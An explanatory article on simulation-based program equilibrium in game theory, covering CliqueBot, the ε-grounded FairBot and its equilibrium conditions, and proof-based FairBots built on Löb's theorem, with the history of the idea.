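# Simulation-based program equilibrium: cooperation between programs that run each other

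## Games played by programs that can read each other

In simulation-based program equilibrium, a topic in game theory, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other players' programs and runs it to choose an action. Program equilibrium also covers programs that compare source code character by character and programs that search for proofs about it. All of these programs are of interest because they let players who care only about their own payoff cooperate in a one-shot game where the standard analysis predicts that they will not.

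Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that such games have real counterparts in AI agents whose code other agents can inspect, smart contracts, and human institutions transparent enough for outsiders to see the rules they follow. The model applies only where the parties disclose their code. Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that someone who deploys a system without disclosing how it works gets none of the effects the model describes.

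### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If Column randomises, cooperating with probability q, Row gets 1 + 4q on average by defecting and 3q by cooperating, so defecting earns 1 + q more for any q. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for Row, and the same holds for Column. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Each player gets 1 in this equilibrium, but would get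 3 if both cooperated.

### Submitting programs instead of moves

A program game is built from an ordinary game, called the base game. Each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other programs and outputs an action in the base game. The players receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

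Delegating to programs changes the prisoner's dilemma only because a program's output can depend on the other program's source code. If players could choose only between CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, the program game would be the same as the original prisoner's dilemma.

The definition doesn't cover programs that run forever and never output an action. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which named the concept, avoids the problem by using a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) instead gives each player a default action that counts as played when the program fails to produce one. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in that case and compare only programs that halt against each other with probability 1. The choice hardly matters for programs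 that compare texts, but it matters a good deal for programs that run one another.

### CliqueBot

The oldest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If Row submits any other program while Column stays with CliqueBot, Column's program finds a mismatch and defects. Row then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both of which are worse than 3. The same is true for Column by symmetry, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

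Defecting still dominates cooperating as an action, but this is no longer enough to determine which program to submit. The dominance argument holds the opponent's action fixed, but a player facing CliqueBot who submits DefectBot instead of CliqueBot also changes the opponent's action. Against CliqueBot, DefectBot earns 1 and CliqueBot earns 3. Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Two CooperateBots are not an equilibrium, because either player could earn 5 by switching to DefectBot.

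A program that compares its opponent's code with its own can't store a complete copy of itself directly, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) avoids this problem with an algorithm in two parts, where the second part is the first part again in quotation marks. The algorithm checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and continues with that same passage in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard also printed a 37-line BASIC program that does the same check. Most later papers assume that a program has access to its own source code, which is harmless because Howard's method can provide it.

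R. Preston McAfee had found the self-recognising program and its use in the prisoner's dilemma before Howard, in an unpublished 1984 paper that Howard learned of just before his own article went to print. Howard's purpose was partly philosophical. Anatol Rapoport had argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same situation must reason their way to the same choice, and so should both cooperate. Howard wanted a version of that argument that avoided puzzles about free will and backward causation, so he replaced the rational players with programs that could read each other, an idea he credits to the economist Ken Binmore. He imagined a tournament in which every entrant meets every other once, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. With five copies of the self-recognising program and five unconditional defectors, each self-recogniser scores 13 points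 and each defector scores 9.

Ten years later, Rubinstein recast the idea as a game between Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and noted that it applies well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz then proved the general theorem.

### Which payoffs an equilibrium can hold

That theorem uses two definitions of feasibility. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible without correlation if the players can achieve it on average by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. It is feasible with correlation if they can achieve it on average when their random choices may depend on each other, for example because they all see the same coin flip.

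The two can come apart. Take a game in which the players get 2 and 1 if both choose *a*, 1 and 2 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they fail to match. A shared coin toss between *a* and *b* gives each player 1.5. Independent choices can't achieve this, because a total of 3 requires the players to match every time, and two people who randomise separately will sometimes miss. (In the prisoner's dilemma above, the two definitions happen to allow exactly the same payoffs.)

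The second definition sets a floor. A player's minimax payoff is the most that the player can secure when all the others act to hold that player's payoff down. In symbols it is

v_i = min over s_−i of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, s_−i),

where s_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, each randomising independently, a_i for player i's own action and u_i for player i's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma Row's best reply to a Column who cooperates with probability q is to defect, for 1 + 4q. Column makes this as small as possible by setting q to 0. The minimax payoff is therefore 1 for each player, the payoff of mutual defection. Payoffs are individually rational if they give every player at least the minimax payoff.

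Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are individually rational and feasible without correlation. Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a family of older results about repeated games.

The proof builds an elaborate CliqueBot, a single program that every player submits. Its text contains each player's strategy in the target outcome and, for every pair of players i and j, the strategy j should use to help hold i to the minimax payoff. When the program runs on behalf of player j, it compares each opponent's text with its own. If player i's text differs, it plays j's part in punishing i. If all the texts match, it plays j's target strategy. A player who alone submits a different program is therefore punished by all the others and gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than that player would get in the target outcome.

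The target outcome need not be fair. Suppose the common program tells Row to toss a fair coin between cooperating and defecting, and tells Column always to cooperate. Row then averages 4 and Column 1.5. Any other program that Column submits will trigger defection and earn at most 1, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. An outcome that gave Column less than 1 could not be an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz's proof spells out only the construction. The reverse direction has a short proof for two players. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees the minimax payoff whatever the opponent does. A player can always submit a program that plays this strategy and ignores the opponent's code (DefectBot, in the prisoner's dilemma), so no equilibrium can give that player less.

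Comparing texts is particularly useful with three or more players because the deviator is the one whose text differs from the others. The punishers therefore don't have to infer from anyone's behaviour who misbehaved first.

### One extra space

The construction is a poor guide to writing programs that will cooperate with strangers' programs. Suppose Row and Column both want to cooperate and both write CliqueBot, but Column types an extra space. Each program compares the texts, finds a difference and defects. Each player gets 1, the same payoff as if neither program had read the other.

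Howard observed in 1988 that inserting spaces in his BASIC program produces a new self-recognising program, and that in a population of such variants, each would cooperate with its own type but not with the others, however small the differences. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an irrelevant comment in the code has the same effect. Changing the order of the clauses does too. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs' text differs, so each defects against the other.

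The mismatched pair isn't an equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching to the other's exact text. If both switch at once, though, their texts still differ. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is much harder when people write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, or when the programs have other work to do. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds run by open-source software. Each fund would prefer that both give to a shared cause, but each is tempted to spend its money on a local one. Their programs might need different code simply because their local causes differ.

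As a partial fix, Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma. Two otherwise different programs could then cooperate, but their subroutines would still have to match exactly, so a difference in spacing or clause order within them would still prevent cooperation.

One would naturally want a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Howard and Rubinstein both considered this and saw that if each program begins by working out what the other will do, neither ever finishes. Rubinstein judged that the rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" was not an algorithm, because two players following it could consistently both cooperate or both defect, and the rule doesn't determine which.

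### Repeated games

People who meet repeatedly follow something close to Rubinstein's rule, and they avoid the circle by responding to the previous meeting. Suppose the players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round the game ends with a fixed probability ε, so that the expected number of rounds is 1/ε. The players never know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in it, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Folk theorems for repeated games show, roughly, that when ε is small the players can sustain any feasible payoffs that exceed everyone's minimax payoff. Tennenholtz notes the likeness to his own theorem, in which programs achieve a similar result in a single round by reading each other's code instead of remembering earlier rounds.

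Grim trigger, the harshest of the well-known strategies, cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Two players who use it expect a total of 3/ε each. A player who instead defects from the start gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1 − ε)/ε. With these payoffs, cooperation is at least as good whenever ε is at most 1/2.

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. It deters defection less than grim trigger does because its punishments end as soon as the opponent cooperates again. A player can defect for 5, cooperate in the next round for 0, and then return to mutual cooperation. Cooperating in both rounds is at least as good only if 3 + 3(1 − ε) ≥ 5, which means ε is at most 1/3.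 A one-shot game has no previous move to copy, so the program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) runs its opponent and copies the result.

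## Copying the opponent without an endless loop: the ε-grounded FairBot

The simplest program that copies its opponent runs the opponent's program with its own source code as the input and plays the action it returns. This works against any opponent that decides without running other programs. The copying program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also defects against CliqueBot, which defects against any program whose source code differs from its own. Oesterheld remarks in Filan's interview that copying would also work if the players submitted their programs one after the other. The second player would see that the first program copies, and would do best by submitting one that cooperates.

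In a program game the players submit at the same time, so both may submit the copying program. Row's program then runs Column's program, which runs Row's program, and so on. Each run waits for the next one's result, so no run ever finishes and neither player gets an action. On a real computer the chain stops only when memory runs out or someone shuts it down.

One possible repair is for each program to compare its text with the opponent's first, cooperate if they match, and run the opponent only if they differ. Exact copies then cooperate immediately. But if one copy has an extra space, the two programs run each other and never finish.

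### Cooperating now and then without looking

The ε-grounded FairBot ends the loop with a random number. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, writes it in three lines, which amount to this:

```
Input: the opponent's program, this program
With probability ε: return Cooperate
Otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program and return its result
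```

The number ε is part of the program's text and is usually small. Suppose both players submit the program with ε = 0.1, and each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. One possible game goes like this:

1. Row's program draws 0.62, so it runs Column's program.
2. This run of Column's program draws 0.35, so it runs Row's program.
3. This second run of Row's program draws 0.87, so it runs Column's program.
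4. This second run of Column's program draws 0.04 and returns "cooperate" without running anything.

The third run receives "cooperate" and returns it to the second, which returns it to the first, so Row's program cooperates. Column's action comes from a separate chain that starts with Column's program. If the first draw in that chain is 0.07, Column's program cooperates immediately.

Each run has to draw its own number. If every run in a chain reused the first draw, the chain would end at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise go on forever.

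Counting down instead of drawing random numbers also prevents an endless loop, but it lets a player gain by deviating. Let FairBot-0 always cooperate, and let each higher-numbered FairBot copy what the opponent does against the FairBot one number below it. Two copies of FairBot-10 always finish, and they cooperate. They aren't an equilibrium, because a player can submit a program that defects against FairBot-10 and cooperates with everything else. FairBot-10 then runs that program against FairBot-9, gets "cooperate" and cooperates, and the deviator earns 5. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this because it always runs the opponent on its own exact text. The opponent's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave differently in the two.

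### Why the chain ends

When two ε-grounded FairBots with the same ε meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so the probability that a chain has more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, although an infinite chain is conceivable because every draw could come out above ε.

The expected number of runs is the sum of the probabilities that the first run happens, that the second happens, and so on:

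1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.1, a chain has 10 runs on average. About 1 chain in 194 has more than 50 runs, and about 1 in 38,000 has more than 100. A game consists of two chains, one for each player's action, so it takes 2/ε runs on average.

The players don't need to agree on ε. If Row uses ε₁ and Column uses ε₂, every pair of consecutive runs has a probability of (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) of continuing, and this is below 1 as long as at least one of the two numbers is positive. The chain that starts with Row's program then has an expected length of

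(2 − ε₁) / (ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₁ε₂),

which reduces to 1/ε when the two numbers are equal. With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01 the average is about 17 runs. Even the naive copying program, for which ε is 0, finishes against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1. A chain between them takes 19 runs on average if it starts with the FairBot and 20 if it starts with the naive program.

### Why both programs cooperate

When two ε-grounded FairBots play each other, every chain of simulations ends in a run that cooperates outright, and every earlier run copies that result. Both programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, even though each run cooperates outright only with probability ε.

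An equation gives the same answer. Let c be the probability that the program cooperates against a copy of itself. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and with probability 1 − ε it does what the copy does, so

c = ε + (1 − ε)c.

Subtracting (1 − ε)c from both sides leaves εc = ε, and therefore c = 1 for any positive ε. For the naive program, where ε is 0, the equation becomes c = c, which holds for every value of c. This is the ambiguity that Rubinstein objected to. Any positive ε, however small, rules out every solution except full cooperation. (The equation assumes that the program returns an action, so it can't replace the proof that the chain ends.)

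If the two players use different values of ε, the probabilities of defection are easier to work with. Row's program defects only if it runs Column's program and gets "defect" back, so its probability of defecting is 1 − ε₁ times that of Column's program. Likewise, the probability for Column's program is 1 − ε₂ times that of Row's. Each probability therefore equals itself multiplied by (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂), which is less than 1, so both probabilities must be 0.

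The copying step doesn't favour cooperation. If the second line of the program is changed to "return Defect", the equation becomes c = (1 − ε)c, whose only solution is c = 0, so two such programs always defect and earn 1 each. They aren't an equilibrium, because a player who switches to CooperateBot gets 3 whenever the other program copies it and 0 whenever that program defects outright, for an average of 2.7 at ε = 0.1. If one player grounds the program in cooperation and the other in defection, both with ε = 0.1, the outcome of each chain of simulations depends on which program acts first without simulating the other. The program grounded in cooperation then cooperates about 53% of the time and the other about 47%.

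### What a deviator can earn

Suppose Column submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Row submits DefectBot. Column's program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise it runs DefectBot and copies its defection. Column gets 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.9 when ε is 0.1. Row gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4ε, or 1.4 for the same ε. This is slightly more than the 1 that each player gets when both submit DefectBot, and far less than the 3 that Row would get by cooperating.

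A player can also defect only some of the time. Suppose Row's program defects with probability d when its input is Column's program. Column's program runs its opponent with probability k = 1 − ε. When it does, it gives Row's program that same input, so the simulated program also defects with probability d, independently of what Row's program does in the real game. Column's program therefore defects with probability kd and cooperates with probability 1 − kd.

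When Row's program defects, Row expects 5(1 − kd) + kd, which is 5 − 4kd. When it cooperates, Row expects 3(1 − kd). Weighting these by d and 1 − d gives

d(5 − 4kd) + (1 − d) · 3(1 − kd) = 3 + (2 − 3k)d − kd².

Row's payoff starts from 3, the payoff of mutual cooperation. A real defection against a cooperating opponent adds 2. A simulated defection, which happens with probability kd, makes Column's program defect and lowers Row's payoff by 3. The last term corrects for cases where both defections happen, because Row then gets 1, while adding the separate effects to 3 would give 2.

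DefectBot has d = 1 and earns 5 − 4k, which is at most 3 when ε ≤ 1/2. Deterring rare defection requires a smaller ε. When d is very small, d² is negligible, so Row gains by deviating unless 2 − 3k ≤ 0, or equivalently ε ≤ 1/3. When ε ≤ 1/3, Row's payoff falls as d increases, so two ε-grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium exactly when ε ≤ 1/3. (If the two programs use different values of ε, both must be at most 1/3, because a deviator's payoff depends on the opponent's ε.) Tit for tat had the same limit in the repeated game.

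When ε is between 1/3 and 1/2, testing the program only against DefectBot can be misleading. At ε = 0.4, DefectBot earns 2.6, less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, so defection seems to be a losing strategy. But k is then 0.6, and the formula becomes 3 + 0.2d − 0.6d², which peaks at about 3.017 when d = 1/6. A program that defects one time in six therefore earns slightly more than it would by always cooperating, while the FairBot's payoff falls from 3 to about 2.68.

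| ε | Average runs per chain | FairBot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff | Best payoff against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 3.017 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.125 |

These limits depend on the payoffs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 5, and he finds that the programs form an equilibrium for ε up to 2/3. With a payoff of 4, the d² term vanishes, leaving 3 + (1 − 3k)d. The sign of 1 − 3k then determines whether defection raises the player's payoff, whatever the value of d, so there is no range of ε in which occasional defection raises it but constant defection does not.

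### Run time, time limits and opponents that never finish

A smaller ε reduces the program's losses to defectors but makes the chains longer. In the interview Filan objects that this is wasteful, since two cooperative programs with a small ε call each other many times before cooperating, as they were always going to. Oesterheld largely agrees, but replies that the computer doesn't have to carry out the calls. A compiler could recognise that both players have submitted programs of this kind and draw the length of the chain directly. The probability that a chain has n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε. The compiler would take the action that the last program in the chain plays without simulating its opponent, then work out how each earlier program responds. For two ε-grounded FairBots that action is always "cooperate" and every response repeats it, so the compiler could output "cooperate" without drawing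 a length.

Filan counters that such a compiler is already proving something about the opponent. Oesterheld agrees, but compares it to ordinary compilers, which recognise particular patterns in code and have no general ability to prove things about programs. The shortcut helps only with opponents that the compiler recognises. This weakness is much milder than CliqueBot's, because failing to recognise an opponent makes the program slower but doesn't change the outcome.

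Time limits are a more serious problem. If the rules stop any chain after N runs, a chain between two FairBots is too long with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep that probability below 1 in 1,000, N has to be at least 66 when ε is 0.1 and at least 688 when ε is 0.01. At ε = 1/3 a limit of 18 is enough, but the program then loses much more to defectors. Such limits are common in practice. Filan took part in a tournament of JavaScript programs on the prediction-market site Manifold, and its rules disqualified any program that ran for too long.

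Even when the limit is generous, an opponent may set its own. A program called BudgetBot, for example, runs its opponent for at most one second, copies the result if there is one, and defects if there isn't. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a blog post on ways to avoid long chains, gives it as an example of a program that is willing to cooperate but can time out against the ε-grounded FairBot. BudgetBot runs the FairBot, which usually runs BudgetBot again, and so on. If this chain takes more than a second, the first BudgetBot defects. The BudgetBot that the FairBot runs has the same time limit, so the FairBot will probably copy a defection too, even though both programs reward cooperation.

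The halting proof does not cover every opponent. If the opponent's program runs forever, the ε-grounded FairBot returns an action only when it cooperates without simulating the opponent, which happens with probability ε. Oesterheld, like Rubinstein, handles this by assigning a default action to programs that never halt. If the default is defection, a program that loops forever has the same effect as DefectBot. This rule works in the mathematical model but cannot be implemented for all programs, because no general method can tell a program that will never finish from one that is slow.

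Programs that normally halt can also fail to do so against the FairBot. Consider a cautious opponent that runs the FairBot twice and cooperates only if it gets "cooperate" both times. With ε = 0.1, each of those two runs has a 90% chance of starting the cautious program again, so every run of the cautious program leads to 1.8 further runs of itself on average. The calls now multiply. If h is the probability that the cautious program ever finishes, then both of its calls must finish, and

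h = (0.1 + 0.9h)².

The smaller solution, h = 1/81, is the correct one for a branching process like this, so the cautious program finishes about 1% of the time. It would always finish if ε were 1/2 or more, but values that high are well outside the range in which the FairBots form an equilibrium. The same branching makes the original version of the program unsuitable for games with several opponents if it runs all of them.

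### An attempt to avoid nested runs

The blog post that describes BudgetBot also describes an attempt to avoid nested runs by checking whether the opponent is nice, instead of simulating the whole encounter. A program is nice if it doesn't try to exploit an opponent that it predicts will cooperate. A player could submit a program that cooperates with nice programs and defects against all others. This program would be nice too, since it would defect only against programs that aren't, so two copies should cooperate without either running the other.

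A quick way to test for niceness is to run the opponent against CooperateBot and see whether it cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot passes quickly, because it either cooperates outright or copies CooperateBot. But the post describes a program that passes the test and still exploits the tester. This exploiter runs its opponent with an empty input in place of a program. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns "cooperate", so the exploiter copies it and cooperates. The tester, however, tries to run the empty input and crashes, and the exploiter responds to a crash by defecting, which earns it 5. According to the post, fixing this one trick wouldn't help, because a program that reads its opponent's code can always tell a test against CooperateBot from the real game. The ε-grounded FairBot is immune to this because, as explained earlier, it runs the opponent on the FairBot's own text.

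The other approach was to inspect the opponent's code, replace every line in which the opponent simulates its own opponent with the result "cooperate", and check whether the edited program could still defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes again, since both of its branches return "cooperate" after the edit. But a program that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot can exploit this check. The edit turns its condition into "cooperate" too, so it passes, although in a real game it would defect against almost any sensible opponent. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* fixes this by replacing only those calls in which the opponent simulates the actual game. This works only if the rules also forbid programs from disguising such calls, for example by giving the opponent's program a second name before running it.

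Two problems remain after the repair. The inspecting program never simulates the game, so when two copies meet, neither finds anything in the other's code to replace. Neither can then establish that the other is nice, so both defect. The inspecting program also approves BudgetBot, because the edit removes the slow call and so any risk of a timeout. In the real game, BudgetBot may still run out of time while running the inspecting program and then defect while the inspecting program cooperates.

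The attempt fails to cooperate with a copy of itself while deterring exploiters, which the ε-grounded FairBot does with a simple design. One commenter on the post suggested keeping the nested runs but limiting them. Each program would start with a fixed number of computing steps and give some of them to every program it runs. Every chain of runs would then end, but this leaves open what a program should do when it runs out of steps.

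### Where the idea came from

The program circulated on the online forum LessWrong years before it appeared in a journal. In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament there for programs that received each other's source code. In the strategy discussion, one commenter posted a program called MimicBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent on MimicBot's source code and returns the result. The commenter noted that two copies would reach an average depth of 1/ε, and asked whether anyone had already written about such a program. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, the literature on program equilibrium hadn't yet dealt with random strategies. In another LessWrong discussion, a reader proposed fixing a loop between two programs the same way, with a 1% chance of cooperating, so several people may have found the idea independently.

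Mennen's rules allowed each program ten seconds. They scored a program that gave no answer as if it had cooperated, and its opponent as if it had defected, so players gained nothing by stalling or by making an opponent stall. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, 21 programs took part, and the three with the highest scores ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, with the winner favouring defection. These results are weak evidence about the ε-grounded FairBot as an equilibrium, which requires only that nobody can do better against it than by cooperating. A tournament entry has to score well against whatever the other entrants submit, and in Filan's interview Oesterheld recalls that many of those programs reacted to superficial features of their opponents' code, such as whether it contained a particular word.

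Jessica Taylor later described a similar program, NicerBot, in a comment on a post by Stuart Armstrong. NicerBot also cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it cooperates with the same probability as the opponent, which it gets from a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that can report the opponent's probability of cooperating even when the opponent is using the same device. NicerBot satisfies the same equation, c = ε + (1 − ε)c, but needs no chain of runs.

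Oesterheld's paper appeared online in November 2018 and in the journal *Theory and Decision* in 2019, so citations give both years. In it, Oesterheld credits Taylor's comment and a private conversation with Abram Demski, gives the program its present name, and uses its similarity to tit for tat to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs.

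## Robustness to rewritten code, and the comparison with proof-searching programs

Only one fact about an opponent affects how the ε-grounded FairBot treats it: the probability q that the opponent cooperates when its input is the FairBot's own text. The FairBot then cooperates with probability

ε + (1 − ε)q.

Simulating programs are robust in the sense that they treat two opponents alike if both produce the same outputs on the same inputs (with the same probabilities, where they randomise), however differently the two are written. Cooper and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer simulation to comparing texts.

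CliqueBot lacks the property. A second program could store a copy of CliqueBot's text, cooperate if its opponent's text matches that copy, and defect otherwise. It would give the same output as CliqueBot on every input. But CliqueBot would cooperate with an exact copy of itself and defect against the second program, whose text is different.

### Rewritten FairBots

The definition doesn't immediately settle what happens when two differently worded FairBots meet. Suppose Column adds a comment to the FairBot's code. The original version runs its opponent on the original text, while Column's version runs its opponent on the text with the comment. An opponent that reacts to comments can respond differently to the two versions, so strictly speaking they don't behave identically. Filan makes a similar point in the interview, that two differently worded CliqueBots behave differently because "equal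 to this program" refers to a different text in each.

The two FairBots still always cooperate with each other. The earlier proof that FairBots with different values of ε cooperate doesn't depend on the programs' wording, so it applies here too. The players can rename variables, reorder clauses or choose different values of ε, as long as each program cooperates outright with some positive probability and otherwise copies the other program's simulated action.

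Running an opponent removes the effect of how the opponent's code is written, but the opponent can still react to how the simulator's code is written. For example, CliqueBot reads the FairBot's code and defects, and the FairBot usually copies it, so both players get what they would if CliqueBot were DefectBot. An opponent could even cooperate only with programs whose text has an even number of characters. Adding one space to a FairBot of even length would then make the opponent defect, and the FairBot would cooperate 10% of the time instead of always.

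Changes in behaviour are harder to judge than changes in wording. Oesterheld says in the interview that it is unclear how a program should treat an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time. The FairBot responds roughly in proportion. With ε = 0.1, it cooperates with such an opponent 95.5% of the time, and the average payoff is about 2.96 for the opponent and 2.94 for the FairBot. CliqueBot would always defect against the same opponent.

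### Searching for a proof

The proof-based FairBot searches a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can encode programs and their runs as numbers, so "this program cooperates when given that input" becomes a statement of arithmetic. According to Oesterheld, the program originated in unpublished work by Slepnev, and Bárász and colleagues first published it in 2014. It is also called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

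A defector can't exploit the proof-based FairBot if its formal system is sound, meaning that the system proves only true statements. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give the argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate. The opponent therefore gets 3 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if it doesn't.

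The outcome is less obvious when two copies play each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, which was the problem with the naive copying program. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules out mutual defection. The theorem is that, for any statement P, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

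Let P be the statement that the proof-based FairBot cooperates with its copy. The argument then has four steps:

1. If P is provable, the program finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true.
2. Step 1 follows from the program's code, so the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both copies find a proof of P, so both cooperate.

Step 2 doesn't work for every statement, because even a sound system, which proves only true statements, can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", Löb's theorem would give it a proof that 0 = 1. For a consistent system, this amounts to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Step 2 works for P because the FairBot's code makes P true whenever a proof of P exists.

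The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as Howard's program contained its own text in quotation marks. S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, and by the theorem's assumption P is then true. So if S is provable, then P is true, which is equivalent to S. The system can follow the same reasoning, so it proves S, and therefore also P.

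Searching for a proof of cooperation, rather than defection, is essential to mutual cooperation. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with the two actions exchanged, shows that two copies of this program defect against each other. The action a program searches for therefore determines whether the copies cooperate, just as the action taken outright does for the ε-grounded FairBot, where grounding both programs in defection makes them defect.

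Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when the proof-based FairBot meets this reversed program, a question that earlier work had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. In their proof system, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must play opposite actions. The proof-based FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the reversed program cooperates.

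### Proofs of limited length

The program described so far can't run on a computer, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. If there is no proof, an unlimited search never ends. A practical version searches only proofs of at most k symbols. There are finitely many of these, so the search always finishes.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to this version, but Critch showed in 2019 that a bounded form of the theorem does. Let P(k) be a statement that depends on k, and suppose the system can prove, for all large k, that if P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then P(k) is true. Then P(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols once k is large enough. Taking P(k) to be "the FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy" gives mutual cooperation. The length of the proof grows much more slowly than k, partly because writing the number k takes only about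 log k symbols. The proof avoids following the circle through one copy after another, which would never fit within k symbols. The two programs may use different limits, as long as both are large enough.

Critch's theorem assumed, among other efficiency assumptions, that the formal system can verify any proof using another proof whose length grows only in proportion to the first. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system and proved that this length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, a weaker bound that is still enough for the theorem. They wrote the whole theory in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. The code runs to about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 deal with this bound. Language models wrote most of it, but this doesn't affect its reliability much because Lean checks the proofs whoever writes them. People still have to make sure that the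 definitions describe the intended programs.

The formal treatment shows that two proof-based FairBots cooperate for every sufficiently large k, but it doesn't give a threshold for k.

### How simulation and proof compare

Duclaux and colleagues regard simulation and proof as closely related, because a finished run of a program is a proof of what the program does. This is true of deterministic programs, the only kind they study, but a single run of a program that randomises shows only what it did with one set of random numbers. Two ε-grounded FairBots always cooperate, but neither can prove this by running the other once.

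Simulation-based and proof-based programs both tolerate an extra space or a reordered clause in an opponent's code. But the proof-based FairBot can treat two opponents that behave identically differently, because its choice depends on what it can prove about their behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with every program except one. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is that program, and cooperates if the search fails. It always cooperates with the proof-based FairBot, just as CooperateBot does. If k is large enough, the proof-based FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. To cooperate with Duclaux and colleagues' program, it would need a proof of at most k symbols that the program's own search, which has the same limit, fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists. The ε-grounded FairBot could run either opponent, given enough time,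 and would cooperate with both.

This difference matters most for programs that are hard to understand. Cooper and colleagues argue that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas a simulating program only has to run the network. In principle, the record of a network's calculations on one input is a proof of its output, but it would be enormous and might exceed the limit on proof length. Filan suggests in the interview that proof-based programs are better understood as models of parties whose beliefs about each other are good but need not be exact proofs. Oesterheld agrees, though this makes the model more metaphorical. Filan adds that he doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

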